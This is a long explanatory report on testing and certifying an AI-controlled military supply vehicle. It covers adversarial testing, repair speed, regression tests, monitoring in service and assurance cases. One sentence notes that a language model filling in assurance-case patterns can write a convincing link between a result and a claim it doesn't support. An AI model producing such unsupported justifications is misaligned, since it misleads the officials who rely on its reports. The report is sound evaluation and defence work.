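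A count of weaknesses is of limited use on its own, because more skilled attackers would find more of them in the same vehicle. If the attackers find nothing, the official needs to know whether they tried for two days or two months. The Department of Defense warns that the testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. Because an enemy could learn from the full report how to attack the vehicle, the team should restrict access to it and give users only what they need to recognise an attack.

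### Comparing the speed of attack and repair

Repairing weaknesses one at a time may never make the system secure. Porter and colleagues argue that an attack will always take fewer resources to develop than a working, certified system. After each repair, the defenders have to check that the rest of the system still works, but the attackers have nothing else to protect. They therefore propose comparing how quickly an enemy can find a new exploit with how quickly the defenders can counter it.

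A simple calculation shows what the comparison can reveal. Suppose an enemy needs A days to find a new exploit after each repair, and the defenders need D days to counter it once the enemy starts using it. The share of time during which the enemy has a working exploit is

D / (A + D).

If the enemy needs 60 days after each repair to find a new attack, and the supply vehicle's programme needs 20 days to fix it, the vehicles are exposed 25% of the time. The 20 days might consist of 3 to notice the attack, 5 to write a repair, 10 to test it and 2 to install it. Automating most of the tests could cut testing to 4 days and exposure to 19%. If the enemy needed only 10 days and the programme still took 20, the vehicles would be exposed 67% of the time.

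The formula assumes that the enemy uses each exploit immediately and has to start again after each repair. But an enemy could save an exploit for an important day, and an old attack may still work after a repair. Porter and colleagues want testers to check for this by trying old attacks on later versions. The estimate of the enemy's speed comes from people playing the enemy, so it is rough at best.

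The study also recommends a separate attack detector, which it compares to an immune system. The programme could update this detector without changing the certified decision software. But an enemy could train attacks against the detector too, so testers would have to measure how quickly it can be updated and how many known attacks it catches.

To measure the speed of repair fairly, Porter and colleagues suggest giving the developer a fixed amount of data, time and money to teach the system something new. For the supply vehicle, that might be two weeks and 500 images of people in snow. Without those limits, a developer could make the system look adaptable by spending far more than would be available in a war.

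### Which old evidence survives an update

The team can list what each earlier test result depended on, such as the detector version, the camera, the brakes and the route. If an update changes anything on that list, the result needs at least a partial retest. This is usually faster than the safe option of retesting everything after each update, and it can catch side effects that retesting only the changed part would miss.

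In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining can change millions of parameters at once, so a developer who retrains a detector with added night images can't promise that its daytime behaviour will stay the same. According to the Department of Defense's manual, even training runs on the same data can produce different models. The team should treat every retrained detector as a new component.

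Regression tests check whether an update has damaged something that used to work. Suppose the developer retrains the supply vehicle's detector to improve its night vision. The team runs both versions on the same 2,000 independent images, each with one person in it.

| Images | Old version missed | New version missed | Found only by new version | Found only by old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 by day | 42 (3.2%) | 67 (5.2%) | 5 | 30 |
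| 700 at night | 160 (22.9%) | 83 (11.9%) | 85 | 8 |
| All 2,000 | 202 (10.1%) | 150 (7.5%) | 90 | 38 |

The overall score has improved, but the detector has become worse by day. The two versions gave different results for 35 daytime images, and the new version was worse on 30 of them. If the update had made no difference by day, a result at least that bad would occur about once in 90,000 tests. The team rejects the update and tells the developer in which conditions the detector has become worse, but doesn't hand over the images.

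Even if the images are secret, a developer who can submit version after version can get a misleadingly good score by chance. Suppose 20 versions all miss 10% of people, and their errors on 500 test images are independent. The best of the 20 will appear to miss only about 7.5%. The team should limit the number of attempts and keep adding new images. The manual lists growing the independent test set over time as an option.

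### Retesting the supply vehicle

Suppose the developer's next version keeps the improvement at night and does no worse by day, but its larger network takes 0.08 seconds longer to process each image. The team reviews its earlier evidence.

| Earlier evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distances | Keep | The brakes, tyres and load haven't changed |
| Proof of the stop logic | Keep after checking that the code is identical | The proof doesn't depend on what the detector reports |
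| Timing on the vehicle's computer | Repeat in full | The vehicle travels 0.8 metres further at top speed before it reacts, and other software may have to wait |
| Emergency stops ordered by the monitor | Repeat a few at the computer's busiest moments | The monitor has its own sensor but may share the computer |
| Decision model | Rebuild the part that covers the detector | The planner still follows the same rules |
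| Earlier failures and scenarios near a performance boundary | Repeat all of them | Retraining may have brought back an old fault or moved a boundary |
| Supervisors' reliance on advice | Repeat a smaller version | Supervisors learned when to doubt the old detector, and the new one makes different mistakes |
| Encounters with people | Repeat in simulation, then live where the versions differ | The detector affects the result directly |

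An updated system's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of encounters in which only the new version fails. If a team runs both versions through the same 10,000 simulated encounters and finds none in which only the new one fails by coming too close, it can be 95% confident that this share is below 3 in 10,000.

If the old vehicle only just met its standard, with an upper limit of 10 failures in 10,000, the limit for the new one is 13 in 10,000. The evidence no longer shows that the standard is met, and because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%. A team that expects frequent updates should therefore leave a margin in its first trial. Showing a limit of 5 in 10,000 would take 5,990 runs without a failure. The calculation also depends on the simulation reproducing the differences between the versions, so the live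 runs should concentrate on encounters where the versions behave differently.

A change of mission can invalidate evidence even if the system has not been updated. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and then has to operate where an enemy blocks the signal. If a commander wanted the supply vehicle to carry wounded soldiers, the proof of its stopping distance would still hold, but the team would need new evidence on whether an emergency stop could injure a patient.

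### Monitoring vehicles in service

Changing conditions can raise the failure rate even if the vehicle works as it did in the tests. Suppose it comes too close to people 0.2 times per 1,000 encounters by day and 5 times per 1,000 at night. When a tenth of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.68 per 1,000, which meets the claim. In winter, when four-tenths happen at night, the rate rises to 2.12 per 1,000.

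The claim fails once night encounters exceed a sixth of the total. The team can set that share as a trigger and act on it before anyone gets hurt, for example by not running the vehicles at night until the detector improves.

Detecting a decline in the vehicle's own performance is harder, because accidents are too rare to show a trend quickly. The team could check the detection distance in 100 randomly chosen daytime encounters each week. If detection distances normally average 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the weekly average has a standard error of 1 metre. An alarm set to go off when the weekly average falls below 37 metres would go off falsely about once in 740 weeks. If a scratched lens cut the true average to 35 metres, the team would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first week.

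The detector can't report a distance for people it never detects, so the average distance could look normal even as it missed more people. The team can compare the detector's reports with readings from the monitor's laser scanner, and have someone check a random sample of the recorded video.

The Department of Defense also suggests plotting failures, wrong decisions and losses of control over time, to measure improvement and predict future performance. It warns that most statistical models for this don't account for changes in the environment. If failures fall from 12 a month to 6 because fewer people walk along the route in winter, the plot will show an improvement even though the system hasn't improved.

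The 2024 manual requires criteria for retesting and a plan for monitoring the system. Each trigger for a retest also needs an immediate response, since the vehicles may be on the road when something changes.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| More than a sixth of encounters happen at night | Run by day only | Night encounters, after any repair |
| Average detection distance falls below 37 metres | Withdraw the affected vehicle and inspect its camera | Detector and live encounters, if the camera is sound |
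| Unexplained halts cluster in one place | Change the route and warn supervisors | Adversarial test of the suspected trick |
| A supervisor has to watch six vehicles instead of four | Keep the limit at four | Response times and missed faults |
| The developer releases new software | Keep the approved version | Regression tests |

The manual also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when problems appear. Returning to an earlier version can be risky if the enemy already knows how to exploit it, so the team should keep a record of its known weaknesses.

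Rule changes can require new evidence too. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, also requires a yearly review of the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Weapons test teams therefore need to check each year whether their evidence still meets the directive.

### Systems that learn in use

If the detector changed itself a little every night, the team could never finish its regression tests. The Department of Defense warns of drift, in which performance gradually moves away from what is needed, and of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning replaces nearly all the original training.

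Forgetting can go unnoticed because the system keeps improving at common tasks. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying in grass. After three months on quiet roads, the detector's success rate rises from 95% to 97% in ordinary encounters but falls from 90% to 60% for people lying in grass. The overall rate still rises by almost two percentage points. To detect the drop, the team would need a permanent test set of rare, important cases, with a separate score for each kind.

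Porter and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the Pentagon not pursue systems that learn continuously in operation. They pointed out that this learning may make a system better or worse. They also doubted that one system could gather enough experience to learn useful tactics. Software that learned to play the video game Dota needed 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a skill level that typically takes a person 10,000 hours. They proposed instead that the Pentagon record new experiences, check the data, retrain systems periodically, and test each update before giving it to the whole fleet.

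The Department of Defense is more open to learning in use. It lists the failure to use such learning where it would have helped as a risk, because an enemy could exploit a system that always responds the same way. For the supply vehicle, periodic retraining is the better choice, since a delay of a few weeks in learning about new obstacles is tolerable. The case for learning in use is stronger when an enemy changes tactics within hours, but there is then even less time to check whether the system has learned the right thing.

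Existing test procedures don't carry over directly to self-learning software, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes. A team can still certify the version it tested, as long as that version stays unchanged. The team can also certify a monitor that doesn't learn, because the proof of the emergency stop holds for any command from the planner.

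The team could also test the learning process. It might let 20 copies of the software each learn from a different simulated month, then test each copy on the rare cases. If all 20 still passed, the team could claim with 95% confidence that at least 86% of such months leave the software able to handle those cases. Running 1,000 test encounters on each copy wouldn't raise that figure, because the team would still have sampled only 20 months of learning.

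If a programme insists on continuous learning, Porter and colleagues propose several levels of recertification. Units would regularly run simple checks of critical behaviour, a battalion-level expert would run more detailed checks less often, and the programme would periodically return every vehicle to a formally tested version.

### Approving one task at a time

The Department of Defense describes task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for particular tasks first and add others as it matures, much as people earn qualifications during training. The approach depends on realistic scenarios and good measures for each task, and judging complex decisions is still partly subjective.

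The scheme modelled on hospital doctors adds a way to gather evidence for the next task. Porter and colleagues give the example of an autonomous fighter that starts with reconnaissance only. While it flies those missions, it records when it would have used electronic attack against enemy equipment. If the records are good enough, testers approve electronic attack, but a person has to authorise each use. The software for the riskier task is already on board, so the records describe the version that testers are asked to approve. If the developer changes that software, some of the evidence no longer applies.

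Suppose the supply vehicle is approved only for empty roads, so a driver takes over in the village while the software records what it would have done. Its choices differ from the driver's in 60 of 1,200 encounters. Reviewers find that the software's choice was more cautious in 45 of these and equally good in 12. In the other 3, it would have passed within 2 metres of a person. That is 2.5 per 1,000 encounters, so the team doesn't extend the approval to the village.

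Even a record without such cases wouldn't show how the software would have approached each situation, because the driver controls the vehicle. The driver may slow to 5 metres per second before a blind bend that the software would have taken at 10. If a person then appears 15 metres ahead, the software's recorded decision to brake looks correct because the vehicle can stop in time, but at 10 metres per second it couldn't have. The team has to test how the software approaches the bend, in simulation or on a closed track, as well as review the decision it recorded there.

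The records also can't show how anyone would have responded to an action the vehicle never took. If the software would have stopped where the driver continued, the recording shows only what happened after the driver continued. It can't show whether a lorry behind would have hit the stopped vehicle. An enemy can't learn from decisions that are only logged, so a behaviour can look safe for months and become exploitable soon after approval.

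Comparing the software with the driver also fails to reveal errors they share. If neither notices a soldier lying in the grass, the record shows agreement. The team could hide dummies in known positions along the route and count how many the software and the driver each miss.

After reviewing the records, the team needs a supervised trial of the new task. The supply vehicle could drive through the village with a safety driver who intervenes only when necessary, then without a driver but with a supervisor watching only that vehicle. Approval for one supervisor to watch four vehicles would need a separate test, because a supervisor who can intervene successfully with one vehicle may not notice when one of four needs intervention.

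Commanders can be tempted to use the riskier function early when it is already on board. The Department of Defense describes a system that commanders want for an imminent operation. Using it might save lives, but some conditions remain untested and it has already behaved in unintended ways. A software lock on unapproved tasks would prevent casual use, but senior commanders may still want the authority to open it. If they do, the team should tell them which tasks are supported only by recorded decisions, and collect data from the operation as a first trial of the new task.

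## Combining the evidence: the assurance case

The official who has to decide about the supply vehicle now has a failure rate, a mathematical proof, a usability score and several other results that nobody can simply add up. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to the assumptions behind it. Nuclear and offshore oil operators have long written a version called a safety case. (All the vehicle's figures are invented.)

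### What goes into a case

The team starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, proof or analysis to support it. For each sub-claim, the team records the evidence, the assumptions and any doubts, which specialists call defeaters. It can answer a doubt by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. The official should see any doubts that remain open.

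For example, the braking proof is the evidence for the sub-claim that the vehicle makes an emergency stop within 17.5 metres. A tester might doubt the proof's assumption about the brakes because the vehicle needed 25 metres to stop on wet gravel. The team could respond by limiting the speed to 8 metres per second, at which the vehicle stops within 16.8 metres even on wet gravel. Without the limit, the sub-claim holds only on dry ground.

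The team also needs a reason to think that its sub-claims are enough. It can check them against Tate's criteria for a trustworthy system, which the Naval Postgraduate School quotes. When people use the system correctly, it should dependably do its job and avoid doing anything undesirable, and its intended users should dependably use it correctly. A case built only on detection and braking would not cover the supervisor.

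Some teams start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a case for the BlueROV2, an undersea vehicle that follows pipelines and avoids rocks. The case combines two patterns, one of them for arguing that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Patterns save work, but a team can easily forget a hazard that has no blank. If a language model fills in the blanks, it can also write a convincing link between a result and a claim that the result doesn't support.

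The Department of Defense lists assurance cases among its practices for acquisition and test strategy, so a team should begin one before testing. The team can then find missing tests by looking for sub-claims without evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025) divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance.

The finished case must also make sense to people who ran none of the tests. According to *ACCESS* (2024), Britain's National Oceanography Centre needs a structured case that explains the safety evidence for its autonomous undersea vehicle to non-specialists.

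### The case for the supply vehicle

The top claim is that four supply vehicles, watched by one supervisor, are safe enough to carry cargo along the 30-kilometre route by day and night for six months.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving vehicle comes within 2 metres of a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 1 failure in 60 live encounters and 10 in 2,000 simulated ones; with a simulated run counted as 0.05 of a live one, the rate could be as high as 3.4% | The right weight for the simulation is uncertain | Not supported |
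| The team knows which conditions make the vehicle unreliable | Designed experiments and searches, which exposed the trouble with a low sun on wet gravel | Nobody may have listed the factor that matters most | Holds by day |
| The team can predict at least 90% of the vehicle's decisions to stop | The decision model agrees with the vehicle in 98.5% of day cases and 76% of night cases | The cases included no snow | Holds by day, fails at night |
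| An old, repeated or misdirected "proceed" can't move the vehicle | The vehicle passed all the tests of the hazard constraints | The hazard analysis probably missed at least four causes | Holds for the known causes |
| The vehicle makes an emergency stop within 17.5 metres | Braking proof and braking runs | Wet gravel | Holds on dry ground |
| The control screen scores at least 70 for usability | Mean score of 72, with a confidence interval of 62 to 82 | Only 12 operators took part | Undecided |
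| Supervisors reject most of the vehicle's wrong advice | They rejected 10 of 40 wrong answers | They faced no real danger in the simulator | Fails |

The official shouldn't approve this claim. The evidence on near misses falls far short of the standard, and the top claim can't be true unless the near-miss claim is. The vehicle may be better than the live runs suggest, since one that just met the standard would still have about a 6% chance of failing at least once in 60 runs. But the simulated failure rate, 0.5%, is also five times what the standard allows.

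Neither of the vehicle's safeguards makes up for the shortfall. The supervisors accepted three-quarters of the wrong advice, so the team can't rely on them to catch the vehicle's errors. With a proven onboard monitor, the team could have settled for a controller that creates a dangerous situation in fewer than 2% of encounters, but the upper limit of 3.4% is too high even for that.

Testing another 26 operators might settle whether the true mean usability score is above 70, but the official would have to refuse either way.

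### What the official could approve

The evidence supports a much smaller operation:

- The vehicles drive themselves only by day, with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon. The detector found a person at 12 degrees and missed them at 9.
- They do so only on two stretches, 18 kilometres in total, that guards keep clear of people on foot. A driver on board takes over everywhere else, including in the village and on the bridge.
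- The monitor limits their speed to 8 metres per second.
- When a vehicle halts, its driver decides what to do. The supervisor's remote "proceed" is switched off.

The vehicle still hasn't shown that it comes too close in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, but there would be far fewer encounters on a guarded route. On the open route, the vehicles would have met people about 36,000 times in six months, so the original standard would have allowed up to 36 near misses. If one person a day slips past the guards, there would be about 180 encounters in the same period, and even a failure rate of 3.4% would lead to only about six expected near misses.

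This also shows how much the restriction depends on the guards. If six people a day got onto the closed stretches, the expected number would exceed 36. The team should therefore count people there before the operation starts and suspend driverless running if the average rises above five a day. Anyone who slips past a guard may also be harder to see than a dummy in a test. With one such person a day, the expected number would reach 36 if the failure rate rose to 20%. The detector's miss rates were at least 20% at night and on wet gravel under a low sun, which is a good reason to keep the limits on light.

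Counting near misses per deployment instead of per encounter breaks the rule that the team should freeze its measures before the final tests. The change is defensible here because the limit of 36 comes from the original standard. The team should still tell the official about the change and let the official make the choice.

Under these restrictions, four drivers still travel the route, so the army spares nobody the risk of an ambush, and villagers lose the use of part of the track. An official could reasonably decide that such a limited deployment isn't worthwhile. The best argument for it is that the vehicles would record what they would have done in the village, and the team needs that record before it can ask for fewer restrictions.

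An approval of this kind resembles a licence. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 study by Tate, Grier and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, examined whether the Pentagon could license autonomous systems based on accumulated evidence. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) explains that a certifying authority would permit use only within limits that testing had identified. The authority might also license particular combinations of people and machines, much as a car licence doesn't cover motorcycles. For the supply vehicle, the licence would specify the stretches of the route, light conditions, speeds and software version it covers, and the training the drivers need.

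Under Tate's scheme, testers would have to give up the separation between developmental, operational and acceptance testing, and measure the system's internal decisions as well as its performance. In return, he expects them to have confidence in the system even in situations nobody tested, because it "is consistently acting for the right reasons". The supply vehicle's decision model gives some support for that confidence during the day, but it isn't accurate enough to rule out rare failures.

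### One assumption under several branches

Several branches of the case depend on the obstacle detector reporting people correctly.

| Branch | What goes wrong if the detector misses people |
|---|---|
| Simulation | If the simulated people are too easy to see, the failure rate is too low |
| Decision model | The model and the vehicle can agree to drive on towards a person whom neither takes into account |
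| Hazard constraints | The vehicle can't stay put for a person who arrives after the supervisor's answer |
| Braking proof | A monitor that relies on the detector orders the stop too late |
| Supervisor | The vehicle doesn't halt or call for help |

Read one branch at a time, the case contains five sound arguments, each with the same small reservation. That reservation matters more than it seems. Suppose an official initially considers a vehicle equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe vehicle always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. But there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that lets any vehicle pass.

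| Tests passed | Confidence that the vehicle is safe, if the assumption is certainly true | Confidence with a 10% chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 90.9% |

The official's confidence should never go above 91%, however many more of these tests the vehicle passes. One equally demanding test that doesn't depend on the assumption would raise that confidence from 90.2% to 98.9%. For the supply vehicle, that might be a live run with hidden dummies, where the testers know each dummy's position and a laser scanner triggers the monitor.

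To find such assumptions, the team can keep one list for the whole case and mark every branch that uses each entry. An entry like "the detector works" is too broad. Tate distinguishes several reasons a vehicle might hit a tree: it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, failed to understand that trees are impassable, planned the wrong path, or chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse. A laser scanner would help the vehicle see the tree but not plan a path around it.

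### When the evidence conflicts

Some results only look contradictory. For example, operators gave the control screen a decent score and then accepted most of the wrong advice. People can like a screen that contributes to their mistakes, so the two results belong under different sub-claims.

Two pieces of evidence truly conflict only when they bear on the same sub-claim. Suppose the developer reports 4,000 daytime encounters on its own track without a failure. By the formula for clean runs, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,300. If that rate held on the route, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing any failure in its 60 live encounters, but it saw one.

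How the team handles the conflicting results could change the official's decision. Simply pooling them would give one failure in 4,060 encounters and an upper limit of about 1.2 per 1,000, which almost meets the standard. The team's own combination of live and simulated runs gave 34 per 1,000.

The team should first check whether both sides measured the same thing. It might find that the developer's track was dry and its dummies stood upright in the open, while the failure the team saw happened on wet gravel with the sun low. Both results could then be right. The team would enter the developer's runs in the case as evidence about people standing on dry ground and keep the failure as evidence about the route. It should also ask to see every run the developer made, including any left out of the 4,000, and repeat a random sample.

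If the team finds no explanation, it should keep both results in the case and look for a test in which the possible explanations predict different outcomes. Until then, it should use the less favourable result for any claim about safety, because wrongly delaying the vehicle does less harm than wrongly releasing it. This isn't always true of a system that protects troops in combat.

### Whether to put a number on the whole case

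An official might ask how confident the team is in the top claim, and some researchers want to calculate an answer. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022) combines evidence from several test phases into measures of confidence in mission success. Expressing confidence as a number makes it easier to compare two designs or see which extra test would help most.

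Evidence of different kinds is hard to combine in one calculation. Suppose a case has seven necessary sub-claims, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or 70%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%, and if no two can be false together, it is 65%. The team seldom knows which figure is closest, because that depends on shared assumptions like the one about the detector. Averaging the probabilities is worse, since six sub-claims at 99% and one at 25% average 88%, although the top claim can't be more than 25% likely.

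Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They found that supporters usually backed a method with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than with an experiment or a historical study. They also showed that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to field a critical system.

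Supporters can reply that an official who signs an approval is acting on some level of confidence even when the number is left out, and that nobody can challenge a level that isn't stated. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make an unvalidated calculation more accurate. The supply vehicle's team should give numbers where it has data, such as the failure rate and the counts of wrong advice. For a question such as whether the hazard analysis missed something important, it should describe the doubt in words and explain which decision would change if the doubt proved right.

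Policy gives the official limited help in setting the threshold. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's core documents for buying software cover testing explicitly but are less specific about how to accept a system whose performance is statistical and varies with its surroundings. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers metrics and operating conditions in more detail.

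### The same results in a more flattering order

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She prefers hazard analysis, in which people look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The supply vehicle's results show how easily this could happen. The statements in the left column below are all true, and a team could build a persuasive case for approval from them.

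| What the team could report | What it would leave out |
|---|---|
| The developer's vehicle completed 4,000 encounters without a failure | The track was dry, and the team's own runs included a failure |
| The decision model agrees with the vehicle 94% of the time | It agrees only 76% of the time at night |
| A proof shows that the vehicle stops within 17.5 metres | On wet gravel, it needs 25 |
| The screen scored 72 against a requirement of 70 | The true mean could be as low as 62 |
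| Supervisors accept 94% of the vehicle's correct advice | They also accept 75% of its wrong advice |

In the best-known real example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. The inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, concentrating them on the main risks and renaming them "risk cases".

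Defenders of assurance cases say that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge, and that recording doubts corrects for the bias. The second claim depends on who chooses the doubts. If the people who write the case also choose them, they may pick the ones they can answer. The supply vehicle's programme could pay a separate group to use the same results to argue that the vehicle isn't safe enough, and the official would read both cases.

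There seem to be few controlled experiments on whether assurance cases improve decisions, and a single accident can't settle the question, because nobody knows what the RAF would have done without a safety case. A programme can still test its own reviewers by planting ten flaws in a copy of the case, such as an out-of-date software version or a missing assumption, and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find four, the 95% confidence interval for the share they would catch runs from 12% to 74%. That interval is wide, but it rules out the idea that the reviewers catch nearly everything.

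### The Virginia Tech framework and its undersea vehicle

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has sponsored a group of universities led by Virginia Tech to develop test methods for AI. By September 2023, Freeman and colleagues had produced a framework for assessing risk over a learning system's life, from model training to field support. They had also written questions for each stage, up to the system's retirement. They surveyed more than 200 papers and found that most academic work concerned what amounts to developmental testing. A team looking for methods to support claims about supervisors or a six-month deployment therefore has much less research to use.

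The next month, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) set out DOT&E's plan to develop a single risk-based framework and apply it first to an uncrewed undersea vehicle. DOT&E would study where existing frameworks had succeeded and failed, draft a new one, try it on the vehicle and then refine it. The plan was probably part of the same effort as the Virginia Tech work, though it doesn't mention the university.

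No result from the undersea vehicle trial seems to be public. The underwater study in the 2023 report concerns a sonar that makes three-dimensional images of the seabed to find unexploded ordnance. That study was meant to show how uncertainty in a simulation affects a judgement about operational performance, and it was still being planned. The two studies of specific fields in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) cover optical sensors and electronic warfare. DOT&E worked with the maritime autonomous system community on test methods in fiscal 2024, so the undersea vehicle trial may have gone ahead. Without published results, it can't be counted as evidence that the framework works.

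Virginia Tech has continued to develop the approach in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025), which again uses electronic warfare as its example. The framework sorts tests into four levels: the existing equipment, the learned components, their integration with people and other systems, and the schedule for retesting. For the supply vehicle, these would be the brakes, the detector, the supervisor's reliance on advice, and the checks after each update.

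TRAITES helps a team choose tests that reduce particular risks, but the team still needs an argument about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposed an assurance-case framework for electronic warfare systems, and the institute later prepared a second version for AI and autonomy in general. The supply vehicle's team could use TRAITES to plan its tests and an assurance case to judge the results.

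The schedule level also affects how long a case stays valid. Lanus and colleagues warn that testers miss faults if they test less often than the developer updates the system. If the supply vehicle's developer releases software every month and the team reviews its case every six months, up to five versions could run while relying on test results from an older one. The approval should therefore be suspended with each new version until the team has checked which branches of the case still hold.
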